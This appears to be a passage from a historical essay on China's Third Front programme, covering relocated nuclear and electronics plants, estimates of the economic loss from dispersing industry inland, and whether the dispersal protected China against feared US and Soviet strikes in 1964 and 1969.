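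Accounts differ on why the project ended. *China's Historical Plutonium Production*, a paper from a University of Nebraska institute, blames the delays of building underground. Zhang connects the project's end to the policy of converting military plants to civilian use after 1978. The two explanations are compatible. By the early 1980s the government was cutting plutonium production at both working reactors and did not need a third. If the caves had taken five years to dig, the plant would have run for a decade before those cuts.

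Plant 827, another cave project, had a similar history. In 1970 the ministry began preparing a site near Yichang in Hubei for two reactors, one of them to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that raises the power of nuclear weapons. By about 1973 the site had a dedicated railway, 97 kilometres of paved mountain road and a huge freight depot. The project ended in the early 1980s with the plant unfinished. Naughton's guess about south-western Hubei may have stemmed from this project.

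Plant 827 took up researchers' time as well as builders'. Physicists at the Institute of Atomic Energy near Beijing built a small test reactor to help design the plant's reactor, and ran 59 experiments on it in 1973 and 1974. The planners then changed the fuel, so the physicists rebuilt the test reactor and ran 200 more experiments between 1978 and 1981. They presumably learned something of general use, but the plant's reactor was never built.

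The ministry had also decided in 1969 to build another uranium plant, at Hanzhong in Shaanxi. It opened in the 1990s for civilian purposes, using imported Russian machines. Of the five large rear projects at Heping, Fuling, Guangyuan, Yichang and Hanzhong, only Heping and Guangyuan produced material for weapons. Both stood above ground, and Heping was on flat land surrounded by mountains.

### The bomb designers

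China's nuclear weapons laboratory, now the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, began in Beijing in 1958, and its main base was built in Qinghai, on the Tibetan plateau. Reed's *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* compares the academy to the American weapons laboratories combined. According to Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, the laboratory's administration moved to Qinghai in March 1965 and left a branch in Beijing. In the late 1960s the government built it another site around Mianyang and Zitong in Sichuan, which the Federation of American Scientists, in *Mianyang / Zitong*, describes as the Third Front counterpart of the Qinghai base.

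The laboratory developed the hydrogen bomb, its greatest success, before it moved to Sichuan. China tested its first atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, in October 1964. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms and releases far more energy. In November 1964 the nuclear minister, Liu Jie, told Zhou Enlai that a hydrogen bomb would probably take three to five years. Mao thought even three years was too slow. The ministry aimed for 1968, but the laboratory first tested a hydrogen bomb in December 1966 and tested another in June 1967. None of the other four early nuclear powers went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb so quickly.

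The main difficulty in the research was theoretical. Two groups had been working on it separately, one at the weapons laboratory and one of nearly forty people at the Institute of Atomic Energy. In January 1965 the ministry brought them together to speed up the work, so we can't conclude that remoteness did the research no harm.

The theorists also seem to have stayed in the east. The deputy minister, Liu Xiyao, visited them every week from 1965, which would have been nearly impossible if they had moved to Qinghai. They had earlier borrowed the Beijing library's whole run of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 to look for hints about foreign designs, but found only a sentence about a "brilliant idea" by the American physicist Edward Teller. Zhang counts a period known as the "100 days in Shanghai" among the milestones of the work, and Shanghai was one of China's most exposed cities.

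The Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), a US government translation of an official Chinese history, describes the construction of a research base in Sichuan for submarine reactors. Work started in September 1965. Two years later the builders had finished only the earthworks for the main building, and none of the fourteen main laboratories was ready. The history blames the delay on the Cultural Revolution.

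In 1967 the Central Military Commission ordered everyone involved to speed up, and in July 1968 Mao sent in the army to help. By the end of 1969 the laboratories had been built, although some still lacked equipment, and ten had begun to produce results. The builders completed the prototype reactor on 28 April 1970 and brought it up to power that July. The project therefore met the government's 1970 deadline despite the two bad years.

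That outcome is impressive, but it depended on the base's high priority. The base got soldiers, help from several ministries and Zhou Enlai's personal attention, none of which an ordinary institute that fell two years behind could expect. By 1987, when the official history was written, the party had also condemned the Cultural Revolution, so there was good reason to blame it for the trouble and little reason to ask whether the site had contributed.

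### Electronics in Guizhou

The electronics industry had a harder time. The Fourth Ministry of Machine Building, which controlled essentially all of China's scarce electronics expertise, tried to create a military electronics complex, called the 083 base, in the mountains of Guizhou. Naughton writes that the project ran into "immense obstacles", though he does not list them.

An electronics factory uses small quantities of many specialised parts and materials, most of which probably had to be brought into Guizhou, one of China's poorest provinces. Its engineers also need to keep up with rapidly changing designs. A uranium plant needs a great deal of electricity and water, but it can run the same process for decades.

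When the government created the Shenzhen special economic zone, next to Hong Kong, some of the Guizhou firms immediately opened "windows" there, outposts that gave them access to foreign technology and customers. The base later moved many of its firms to the suburbs of Guiyang, the provincial capital, and took the name Zhenhua. It also moved substantial operations to Shenzhen, and Naughton traces the city's start as an electronics centre to this move. He adds that Ren Zhengfei, who had also worked on the Third Front, seems to have made the same calculation when he founded the telecommunications company Huawei in Shenzhen.

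Zhenhua still exists and has its headquarters in Guiyang. The China Electronics Corporation, a state group formed from the ministry's old firms, took it over and reorganised it in 2010, and moved its own headquarters to Shenzhen in December 2021. Both companies have large civilian businesses, but according to Naughton their core task is still to supply electronics to the armed forces and the space programme. So at least some of the skills the ministry sent to Guizhou survived, even though the original mountain base did not work well.

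The rush to Shenzhen is fairly good evidence that engineers and managers found Guizhou a bad place for electronics. It is weaker evidence of how much the location had held firms back before then, because Shenzhen's great advantage was access to foreign technology through Hong Kong. In the 1960s and 1970s, a military electronics firm on the coast would have had little of that access either.

### Institutes, universities and split teams

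The plans included moving universities and research institutes from the beginning. The largest known cluster of military research grew up at Mianyang, then a small county in northern Sichuan. Chen (2011) reports in *Mianyang* that more than forty defence enterprises and military research institutions moved or started there during the Third Front. They included the weapons laboratory, an aerodynamics centre with the biggest wind tunnels in Asia, and an institute for gas turbines, the type of engine that powers jet aircraft. Chen's count includes factories as well as institutes and covers only Mianyang, so it can't be used to estimate a national total.

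Mianyang was less isolated than many Third Front sites. Mountains sheltered it, but it had a main railway and a national highway and was only about 90 kilometres from Chengdu. The government also put so many institutes in one county that it relocated them more than it dispersed them, so scientists who were far from colleagues in Beijing may still have had others in the next valley.

The effect of the moves on daily research is poorly documented, but there are a few definite cases. In 1970 the Institute of Atomic Energy near Beijing began operating a fast-neutron assembly it had built, a small device that produces almost no power and lets physicists measure how a chain reaction behaves. The assembly was moved to Sichuan a year later as part of the Third Front and returned in 1986. For those fifteen years, the institute's physicists could use it only by travelling to Sichuan.

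The split at Jiuquan is the clearest case of a divided team, and it benefited the new plant. But the third group of staff went to Project 816, so some of the few people in China who had run a plutonium reactor moved to one that never started.

Nuclear scientists, at least, tended to stay. *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao, 2026), a review of three books on China's nuclear programme, describes closely guarded, largely self-sufficient communities where many of the scientists' children entered the same work. Wei Shijie, whose autobiographical novel is one of the three books, joined the Qinghai base in 1964 at 23 and spent 26 years in the programme. He recalled salaries several times those of other physicists, and supplies of Maotai, a rationed liquor. The nuclear programme reportedly took more than half of the country's defence research budget from 1965 to 1979, so it could afford to treat its staff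 well. Other institutes had less to offer, and the nuclear record is probably close to the best that research in the Third Front achieved.

### Were the weapons programmes delayed?

None of these histories measures how much the moves slowed research. The dates can rule out some explanations, however.

| Years | Moves and new sites | Weapons and space milestones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1964–1965 | Search for rear nuclear sites; weapons laboratory's administration goes to Qinghai; submarine-reactor base begun | First atomic bomb test, October 1964 |
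| 1966–1968 | Building starts at Heping and Fuling | Hydrogen bomb tests, December 1966 and June 1967; first test of a plutonium weapon, December 1968 |
| 1969–1971 | Jiuquan's staff split; Guangyuan begun; Heping opens; fast-neutron assembly goes to Sichuan | First satellite, April 1970; submarine reactor at power, July 1970 |
| 1972–1976 | Guangyuan's reactor and extraction plant open | First nuclear submarine enters service, 1974 |

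China built its hydrogen bomb before the first rear plant opened in 1970, so the bomb can't be evidence that dispersal was harmless. The satellite and the submarine reactor are more relevant because both were completed while people and equipment were still moving. Neither was obviously late, but both were national priorities, and their teams might have finished sooner if they hadn't moved.

The damage from relocation should be clearest in 1969 to 1971, when the second wave of the Third Front was at its height. But the Cultural Revolution also hit the weapons laboratory hardest in those years, so the cause of any delay is impossible to isolate. Zhao reports that roughly 80 per cent of the managers in the laboratory's facilities, and about 90 per cent of its senior and mid-level scientists and technicians, were persecuted. Wu Jilin, the director of the nuclear base, died, as did many of the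 programme's most capable experts. The authorities detained others, including Wei, on charges of plotting. Losses on that scale would hide the effect of a longer journey or a missing instrument.

Builders began Jiuquan's main extraction plant in April 1966 and finished it in early 1970, more than a year late. Zhang attributes the delay to the Cultural Revolution. The plant was at the original site, beside a working reactor, and was not part of the relocation. Politics alone could therefore delay a nuclear project by a year, so similar delays at the new sites may not have been caused by their location.

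The number of nuclear tests is another possible measure, though a crude one. China held ten in the 1960s, nearly two a year from the first test onwards, and about 35 from 1970 to 1996, or 1.3 a year. Research may have slowed because the laboratory moved to Sichuan, but the persecution could explain the drop just as well, and after 1978 the government was deliberately spending less. Under Deng Xiaoping it stopped work on two types of short-range nuclear warhead. Zhao writes that it did not even provide enough money to ensure that the DF-5, China's only intercontinental missile at the time, could reliably reach the United States.

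## Measuring what was lost

We can judge the weapons programmes by their dates. But most of the Third Front consisted of ordinary steelworks, mines and machine plants, which should be judged by how much they produced for the money. That means comparing their output with what the same money would have produced at the sites planners would otherwise have chosen. Nobody can observe that alternative, so economists have had to use cruder measures, such as how much equipment stood idle or the output of whole provinces.

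### Plants that were never complete

Cost overruns on the Third Front are hard to measure. A project that began before its engineers had finished the design had no reliable budget to exceed, and the national plan was not much more reliable. 丸川 (1993), in *中国の「三線建設」（II）*, a Japanese study of the programme, describes how ministries and provinces kept asking for more money mid-year. In 1970 they obtained about 5 billion yuan on top of the original plan, mainly for arms plants and the Third Front.

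A more useful measure is the share of construction spending that became finished buildings and machines. For China as a whole, it was 59.5 per cent in 1966–1970 and 61.4 per cent in 1971–1975. 丸川 calls these the lowest rates since the Communists took power, and attributes them to the many projects that stopped before producing anything.

Naughton's rule of thumb is that about 1.5 yuan of investment usually created 1 yuan of fixed assets, a rate of 67 per cent. The national rate was therefore only six or seven points below normal. If projects outside the Third Front achieved the normal rate, and the Third Front received 39 per cent of the money, its rate was about 51 per cent. The true figure was probably somewhat higher, because the Cultural Revolution disrupted building everywhere. Some of the unfinished plants opened later, so part of this loss was a delay.

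Other money was lost outright. At Wuyang in Henan, near the Jiaozuo–Zhicheng railway, the government set out to build a huge steelworks that would do everything from mining the ore to rolling the steel. Four years after work began, the builders learned that the local ore contained uranium and that they could not use it to make iron. They abandoned the mine, furnaces and steelmaking shop and kept only the rolling mill. 丸川 puts the waste at several hundred million yuan, far more than a proper survey of the ore would have cost.

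Two other steelworks, at Shuicheng in Guizhou and Jiuquan in Gansu, had the opposite problem. The Jiuquan steelworks was a separate enterprise from the nuclear complex. Naughton gives both plants' output for 1985, about twenty years after the Third Front began. The last column is calculated from his figures.

| Steelworks | Pig iron, 1985 (tonnes) | Steel, 1985 (tonnes) | Steel per 100 tonnes of iron |
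| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jiuquan | 620,000 | 5,900 | 1 tonne |
| Shuicheng | 500,000 | 35,000 | 7 tonnes |

A blast furnace turns ore into pig iron, which is brittle because it contains so much carbon. Steelmakers burn off most of the carbon, and a rolling mill shapes the steel into plates, rails or bars. A complete steelworks does all this on one site, so the iron is still molten when it reaches the steelmaking shop. Such a works produces roughly as much steel as iron. Jiuquan and Shuicheng had to let nearly all their iron cool. Making steel from it meant carrying it to another works and melting it again.

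Other factories could use the 1.12 million tonnes of iron. But the government had paid for the power supply, housing and transport links of two steelworks, and both plants made iron rather than steel. Anyone who counted Third Front plants in operation would have listed both as successes. The missing steel also mattered because the base was meant to produce its own weapons.

The first reason 丸川 lists for the Third Front's poor returns is this kind of gap, in which one part of a plant was missing or too small, so the rest could not reach its planned output. A small saving or mistake could therefore cause a large loss. A factory that has spent nine tenths of its budget may produce nothing until it spends the last tenth.

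Some losses show up only in running costs. The Hailin Bearing Factory was built 80 kilometres from Tianshui, in Gansu, at a site where the water turned out to be contaminated. According to Naughton, lorries had to bring in its drinking water from then on.

### Plants with nothing to do

Plants that did open often had little work. The 083 electronics base in Guizhou was using only about 16 per cent of its equipment in 1983. In a sample survey in August 1987, Third Front arms plants were using around 30 per cent of theirs, and an even smaller share of their most precise and advanced machines. 丸川 adds that civilian machinery plants left about 40 per cent of their capacity idle. Steel, materials and energy did better, but he is sure that at least 20 billion yuan's worth of equipment stood unused across the region, which would be about a tenth of the Third Front's total cost.

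These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The government had built the arms plants to supply a war, so they were bound to have spare capacity in peacetime. It also cut defence orders after 1979, and an arms factory in Shanghai would have lost orders too. To find out what the location cost, we would need the same figures for arms plants on the coast, which 丸川 doesn't give.

Damage to the plants is easier to attribute to where they were built. In a later essay, *「三線建設」と中国西部地域の現在*, 丸川 reports that landslides and floods destroyed some factories. In the caves, damp ruined machinery and made workers ill.

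Officials who surveyed about 2,000 Third Front enterprises and institutions in 1985 judged 48 per cent of them basically successful. Another 45 per cent had problems that kept them from using their full capacity, and the remaining 7 per cent were so badly located that they had no future where they were. Batson reports the same 48 per cent from an official review in 1984, which was probably the same exercise. Because the survey counted a large steelworks and a small tool factory as one each, its percentages don't show what share of the money went to the successful plants.

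### From plants to the whole country

We need two numbers to calculate the national loss. The dispersed share, s, is the fraction of investment that goes to dispersed sites. The relative yield, r, is the output per yuan at those sites divided by the output per yuan at the sites that planners would otherwise have chosen.

Suppose that every yuan invested at the ordinary sites adds one unit of output. If the government disperses a share s, the ordinary sites receive 1 − s and add 1 − s units, while the dispersed sites receive s and add only s × r. Total new output is then 1 − s + sr, when it could have been 1. The loss, as a fraction of what new investment could have produced, is therefore

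L = s(1 − r).

For the Third Front, s is about 0.39. If we assume for the moment that a yuan invested in the mountains produced half as much as a yuan invested elsewhere, r is 0.5 and L is 0.39 × 0.5, or 19.5 per cent, which means new investment would have produced about a fifth less than it could have.

Industry as a whole lost less than that, because existing factories went on producing. The loss in total industrial output is L multiplied by the share of output that would have come from newly added capital. 丸川's figures imply that industrial output rose from about 140 billion yuan in 1965 to 320 billion in 1975. If new investment accounted for the whole increase, then without the Third Front's losses it would have supplied about 60 per cent of 1975 output. That is too high, since old factories can also produce more by hiring workers or running extra shifts. A share of 40 per cent would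 mean that old factories supplied about a third of the increase.

| Relative yield r (assumed) | Loss of new output, s = 0.39 | Loss of all industrial output if new capital supplies 60% | The same if new capital supplies 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 27.3% | 16.4% | 10.9% |
| 0.4 | 23.4% | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 11.7% | 7.8% |
| 0.6 | 15.6% | 9.4% | 6.2% |
| 0.7 | 11.7% | 7.0% | 4.7% |
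| 0.8 | 7.8% | 4.7% | 3.1% |

The value of s is also debatable, because the interior would have received some of the investment anyway. By Naughton's figures, Sichuan's share of national investment rose from 7.5 per cent in 1963–1965 to 13.3 per cent in 1966–1970, then fell to 7.9 per cent in 1971–1975, so its earlier share was more than half of its peak share. If the Third Front diverted only a fifth of national investment, s is 0.2, and with r at 0.5 the loss of new output falls to 10 per cent.

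I think that is too low, though, because the planners put much of the money for Sichuan into mountain valleys. Without the Third Front, most of it would have gone to ordinary sites in cities such as Chengdu.

### An estimate from the provinces

Marukawa (丸川) compared industrial investment in eleven Third Front provinces and regions with investment in the rest of China. He treated heavy-industry investment in those eleven as roughly equal to total Third Front investment, excluding railways. The rise in output shown in the table is the product of his other two figures.

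| 1966–1975 | Investment (billion yuan) | Rise in yearly output (billion yuan) | Rise per yuan invested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy industry, Third Front provinces | 68.8 | 30.6 | 0.445 |
| Heavy industry, elsewhere | 68.6 | 80.9 | 1.179 |
| Light industry, Third Front provinces | 5.1 | 18.0 | 3.507 |
| Light industry, elsewhere | 9.4 | 51.0 | 5.409 |

The two groups of provinces received almost the same amount for heavy industry, but the Third Front provinces produced well under half as much output from it. Their relative yield was 0.38 (0.445 divided by 1.179). With half the money dispersed, L is 31 per cent for heavy industry. That is about 50 billion yuan of lost output in 1975, or 14 per cent of what all Chinese industry would otherwise have produced.

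丸川's own estimate is much higher. It puts industrial output in 1975 nearly 40 per cent below what it would have been without the Third Front, a loss of 205 billion yuan. He assumes the money would otherwise have gone to a mix of all other industry, including light industry such as textiles and food. That mix added 3.43 yuan of output per yuan invested.

He openly assumes that returns would have stayed the same however much money was invested. This is hard to believe. His mix would have put about 41 billion yuan more into light industry, which received less than 15 billion in the whole decade. Chinese farms could hardly have grown enough cotton and sugar to supply that many new mills.

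The 40 per cent figure is higher than the 14 per cent figure because it is based on replacing steel with cloth as well as moving the factories. The 14 per cent figure is the better measure of the cost of dispersal, since it compares heavy industry with heavy industry. It may be too low as a measure of the cost of the whole Third Front policy, because the plan that Mao rejected in 1964 favoured consumer goods, and some of the money would probably have gone to light industry.

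The relative yield of 0.38 could be too low or too high. In 1975 many Third Front plants, including the truck works at Shiyan, were unfinished or had barely started, and they produced more per yuan later. But the eleven provinces also contained older factories on better sites, which would raise the figure. 丸川 points out in his later essay that the most successful inland firms, such as the vehicle maker Chang'an and the television maker Changhong, date from before the Third Front and stand on flat land near large cities. The mountain plants alone must have done worse than the provincial average.

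Adjusting for growth at old factories makes little difference to the comparison. The coast had more of these factories, and the comparison may credit their growth to new investment. But heavy industry in the Third Front provinces started from about 18 billion yuan of output in 1965, against 50 billion elsewhere, and both grew to roughly 2.6 or 2.7 times their starting level. If we assume that old factories everywhere would have raised their output by half without new investment, the relative yield rises only from 0.38 to 0.39.

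Those growth rates also help explain why people disagree about the Third Front. By growth rate, the interior kept pace with the coast, but the coast achieved the same growth on a base nearly three times as large, with the same amount of money.

Naughton judged in 1988 that the Third Front did more far-reaching damage to China's development than the disruption of the Cultural Revolution. This can't be tested with the provincial figures, because the Cultural Revolution lowered output in both groups of provinces and so largely cancels out in the ratio between them. In *文革期間的國民經濟* (2016), 楊繼繩 argues that growth in those years came from heavy use of resources, with a poor return, and that the root cause was the government's abolition of the market. If he is right, investment on the coast was also inefficient, and the Third Front did badly even compared with that.

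### Prices and people

Planned prices make the Third Front look worse than it was. Planners kept prices low for ore, coal and other basic materials and high for manufactured goods. A mine in Guizhou could therefore supply coal that a coastal factory badly needed, while most of the recorded value appeared in the factory's accounts. Weapons prices are an even poorer measure of value, since the state was the only buyer.

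The transfer of the coast's best workers and machines, by contrast, makes the interior's relative yield look better than it was, because it lowered the coastal output we compare it with. 丸川 adds that coastal firms spent time and labour helping to build the inland plants. Many got no money even to replace worn-out equipment, and most imported technology went inland. These burdens also inflate the relative yield, and the calculation leaves out the coast's lost output.

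Nobody has measured either effect, but some simple assumptions show how much they might matter. If fair prices would have raised the value of Third Front output by a quarter relative to the coast's, the relative yield rises to 0.47 and the loss in new heavy-industrial output falls from 31 to 26 per cent. If prices were fair but coastal investment yielded 10 per cent less than it would have had the skilled people stayed, the loss rises to 38 per cent. Making both adjustments gives a loss of 34 per cent. Which effect is larger depends on the assumptions.

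The human loss continued after the transfers. In a note to 刘洪海's article *论我国三线企业的根本性改造*, an editor complained that large numbers of excellent scientists and engineers, along with their equipment, were still stuck in the Third Front with no chance to take part in China's modernisation.

Other costs fell outside industry. 丸川 reports that railways elsewhere got too little money while the government was building lines in the west, and that transport then became a serious bottleneck for the whole economy. Farming and cities were also underfunded. Meyskens notes that his total for the programme covers only capital construction and leaves out long-term economic costs of this kind.

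### Was it wasted?

In 1982, in the library of Wuhan University, Naughton found an article in which a Chinese economist lamented that "we wasted 100 billion yuan on the Third Front." That would be about half of the 205 billion yuan the program cost. Naughton, who tells the story in his 2024 essay, doesn't say how the economist arrived at the number.

If we write off every enterprise that the officials of 1985 did not call successful, we get a similar figure of 107 billion yuan, or 52 per cent of 205 billion. That is too harsh, because most of those enterprises were producing something. If we assume that the middle group was worth half of what it cost, the waste falls to about 60 billion yuan and the relative yield is about 0.7, nearly twice the provincial estimate. However, the officials were probably generous, and a "basically successful" plant could still produce less than it would have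 on the coast.

In 2024, Naughton wrote that many Third Front plants produced nothing, and that many others made tiny, uneconomic batches that workers more or less assembled by hand. He thinks Chinese writers avoid the subject of waste, and that the one thing they cannot say is that "perhaps it was all for nothing". He doesn't count the plants that failed. His main evidence is that so many factories and skilled workers later moved to the cities, which suggests that the original sites were costly. But "all for nothing" overstates how little the plants produced, since the Guangyuan reactor made plutonium, Shiyan eventually made a great many trucks, and the steelworks at Panzhihua is still running.

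The programme has defenders, especially in Sichuan. 丸川 cites a group at the Sichuan Academy of Social Sciences who argued that Third Front firms got into trouble because the government switched its support to the coast too abruptly after 1978, and that more investment would rescue them. They have a point about the arms plants, which lost their orders. But the provincial comparison ends in 1975, so the poor returns it shows came before the policy changed. In his later essay, 丸川 remarks that Sichuan's economists often praise the Third Front's legacy in print but do not seem to believe it.

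In Gansu, home of the Jiuquan steelworks, 代 (2010) counts more than 700 projects and 15.6 billion yuan of capital construction between 1965 and 1980, two thirds of it after 1970. He credits this investment with strengthening the province's economy and laying the foundation for its later growth. This may well be true, but any province would have benefited from so much money.

Meyskens writes that if the leadership had kept to its original plans, the interior would probably have had less industry and the gap between regions would have been wider. Fan and Zou find lasting gains in the places that received the plants. Both findings are compatible with a large national loss, because a county can gain from a factory even if that factory would have produced twice as much somewhere else.

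The claim about regional gaps is more doubtful, at least for the years of construction. According to 丸川, income per head fell from 74 per cent of the national average in 1965 to 58 per cent in 1975 in Sichuan, and from 63 to 41 per cent in Guizhou. Low prices for coal and metals may explain part of the fall, because both provinces came to depend more on heavy industry. Without the Third Front, both might have fallen further behind. But 丸川 offers a simpler explanation for Guizhou, which is that the new plants had almost no dealings with the province's other industries and so did little to raise local incomes.

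## What protection the dispersal bought

Losing about a seventh of its industrial output by 1975 would still have been worthwhile for China if it had saved the country from defeat. Whether the loss was worthwhile depends on how likely an attack was, how much the mountain plants would have saved if one came, and whether they made an attack less likely.

### What the Americans considered

In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace what followed.

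In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests, from diplomatic pressure to a tactical nuclear weapon. Their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, called overt force "unrealistic", but the Chiefs thought it would work better with Soviet approval. In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or let the United States do so. Khrushchev was not interested.

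American officials then considered acting without him. In December the Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many sorties that they proposed studying a nuclear one. The CIA also talked with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, about a commando raid. Kennedy doubted that aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men could reach a site as distant as Baotou without being shot down.

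Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, set out the case against a strike in April 1964. He warned that the United States might not have found all the targets, and that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Even a successful strike would gain only four or five years, because China would probably rebuild, this time underground. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson agreed with his advisers that it was better to let China test its bomb than to launch an unprovoked attack alone. They left open a strike if war broke out for some other reason.

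The danger was therefore real but narrower than the one the Third Front was meant to meet, because these officials were discussing attacks on a handful of nuclear sites rather than on the fourteen cities that held most of China's defence industry. A wider war could still have started over Vietnam. In November 1964 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Chiefs that heavy bombing of North Vietnam would make it worth hitting China's nuclear plants as well.

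Chinese leaders couldn't see these papers, but they could follow the American press. On 1 August 1963 Kennedy told a press conference that China presented a "menacing situation" and that he wanted to take steps to reduce its chances of becoming a nuclear power. That autumn the columnist Stewart Alsop wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that Kennedy's inner circle had agreed in principle to stop China by whatever means. China's nuclear ministry began looking for safer sites the following March. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Zhou Enlai approved the south-western base a month before President Johnson ruled out an unprovoked strike, a decision Zhou had no way of learning about.

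### The Soviet threat of 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) argues that Mao meant to deter a Soviet attack, but that Moscow saw only aggression. The Soviet Union had doubled its conventional forces near the border in three years. The Nautilus Institute's *1969 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000) mentions preparation for a strike on China's nuclear and missile plants as one possible reason for the buildup.

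On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working under diplomatic cover, asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr 2001) published the American record of the conversation. The State Department treated the question as a curiosity and put the chance of a strike at less than fifty-fifty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, disagreed, writing that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". Burr leaves open whether Davydov was testing the reaction to a real plan or trying to frighten the Chinese.

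The Soviet nuclear threats did frighten Chinese leaders. According to Gerson, the leaders dismissed them until 27 August, when the director of the CIA told the press that Moscow had been sounding out foreign governments. The change was probably more gradual, since Burr's documents include an early August report that Zhou was already worried about a pre-emptive attack. By mid-October Mao and the rest of the central leadership had fled Beijing. On 18 October China put its small nuclear force on full alert, the only time it has done so.

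### Would the plants have survived and kept working?

Nobody ever bombed the Third Front, so any answer rests on reasoning from its layout and on what its enemies knew.

Dispersal would probably have helped a good deal against conventional bombing. In 1963 the Chiefs would have needed a daunting number of sorties to destroy a few nuclear sites, and each additional site in the mountains would have raised that number. China could do little to stop the bombers. Meyskens told Galway, in *From Mao's Third Front to Xi's Belt and Road Initiative*, that China never had a significant air force or navy, and that its missiles couldn't reach Moscow until 1971 or the American east coast until 1981.

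Concealment worked only in part. American analysts used spy planes and satellites to track the new cities, factories and railways, and estimated what some of them made. But they sometimes misjudged what they saw. They believed Baotou had a plutonium reactor, when it had only a fuel plant. In August 1964 they said the Lanzhou enrichment plant was behind schedule, seven months after it had produced its first satisfactory weapons material. An attacker who had found most of the big plants could therefore still have bombed the wrong ones.

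Dispersal would have given less protection against a large nuclear attack, because each superpower had enough warheads to aim one at every project it could find. Naughton is unsure whether small, half-finished machinery plants would have survived even an attack aimed at China's nuclear programme, and he points out that the large cities were exposed too.

Plants that survived an attack might also have been unable to operate, because they depended on one another. Panzhihua's steelworks needed coal brought by rail from Guizhou. The line had hundreds of bridges and tunnels, and damage to a critical one could have stopped traffic. The base would then have had the same weakness that had worried the War Department about the coast.

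The truck works at Shiyan had a similar problem on a smaller scale, because scattering the parts of a production line protects the machines better than it protects output. Suppose that each of its 23 sub-factories had a 95 per cent chance of surviving a raid, independently of the others, and that the works needed all of them. The chance that it could carry on without repairs would be 0.95 to the power of 23, or 31 per cent. It would still have been better off than a single factory that took a direct hit, since rebuilding one workshop is quicker than rebuilding all 23.

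The Small Third Front was better suited to being cut off. As Meyskens describes it, China planned to fight a stronger enemy by letting it invade and wearing it down in a long guerrilla war. Militias fighting that kind of war need rifles, grenades and mines, which Guangdong's small mountain factories made. The factories would eventually have run out of metal and explosives, but a province with a stockpile could have kept arming its militia for some time without the steelworks at Panzhihua.

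### How much stayed exposed, and for how long

Ten years of enormous spending on the Third Front barely changed the share of China's industry that an attack on the old industrial regions would have hit. In the figures Marukawa (丸川) used to compare provinces, regions outside the Third Front had about 74 per cent of the country's heavy-industrial output in 1965 and 73 per cent in 1975. Not all of that was on the coast, and some of the rest was in inland cities that an enemy could also have bombed.

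The amount of industry in the interior is a fairer test of protection than its share of the national total, because an army needs a certain number of shells. Heavy industry in the Third Front provinces grew from about 18 billion yuan of output in 1965 to 49 billion in 1975. If China had lost all its industry outside those provinces in 1975, it would still have had nearly as much heavy industry as the rest of the country had in 1965. Some of this growth would have happened without the Third Front, but it is the strongest evidence that the programme gave China real protection, provided that the surviving plants could get power, ore and transport.

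Much of the protection came too late. In the autumn of 1969, when war with the Soviet Union looked closest, the Chengdu–Kunming railway was unfinished, and neither of the two duplicate nuclear plants that eventually worked had opened. Weeks after the nuclear alert, the government split up the staff of its only working plutonium reactor. Many of the projects ordered in 1969 would have been finished only after Nixon's visit in 1972 removed half of the threat.

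There is no good measure of how much production China lost while machines were being moved. The loss was probably modest nationally, because most of the Third Front was new construction. But a single factory could be out of action for a long time, and if it was the only maker of some part, its customers could run short too. The larger risk was tying up so much of the construction budget in projects that couldn't yet produce anything.

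### Did it deter anyone?

The usual justification in China, as Naughton summarises it, is that the country faced unpredictable enemies and had to show that it would defend its independence, in a protracted war if necessary. But the Third Front was secret, and a programme can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. Meyskens has found American intelligence reports on individual projects, but no evidence that analysts understood the projects as parts of one campaign to prepare for war.

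China sent signals to Moscow in 1969 mainly by means other than moving industry inland. Its leaders mobilised the population openly, which State Department analysts thought was partly meant to deter Moscow. Gerson concludes that China relied mainly on its huge manpower and its readiness for a long non-nuclear war, because it had little confidence in its few nuclear weapons. Inland arms factories would have made that readiness more believable to anyone who knew of them. But Soviet threats still partly worked, forcing China into border talks it had been refusing.

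The American records suggest that China was already hard enough to attack without the dispersal. In his paper of April 1964, written a month before Mao proposed the Third Front, Robert Johnson expected China to rebuild after a strike, whether or not it had spare plants, because it was determined to have the bomb. In June 1969 State Department specialists gave a similar reason for doubting that the Soviet Union would strike: it couldn't permanently remove the Chinese military threat. Backup plants strengthened this argument by shortening the delay that a strike could cause, but there is no sign that they were the reason for the argument.

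The absence of an attack is weak evidence that the Third Front worked, or that it was never needed. Suppose the chance of an attack without the programme was 20 per cent, and we think it equally likely that the programme halved that risk or did nothing. The chance of peace was then 90 per cent if the programme halved the risk and 80 per cent if it did nothing. Because peace lasted, we should be more confident that the programme halved the risk, but only 53 per cent confident instead of 50.

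There are also other explanations for why China was not attacked. In 1964, President Johnson wanted to avoid a war with China and was weeks from an election. In 1969, the border talks lowered the tension, and the United States may also have helped. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* discusses the theory that Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert to discourage a Soviet strike on China.

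Naughton concludes that Third Front facilities played a purely symbolic role and "never provided any concrete military benefits". That claim goes too far if it includes the rear nuclear plants, which made material for weapons. It is also a demanding standard for facilities built as insurance against war, which have no visible benefit unless war comes.

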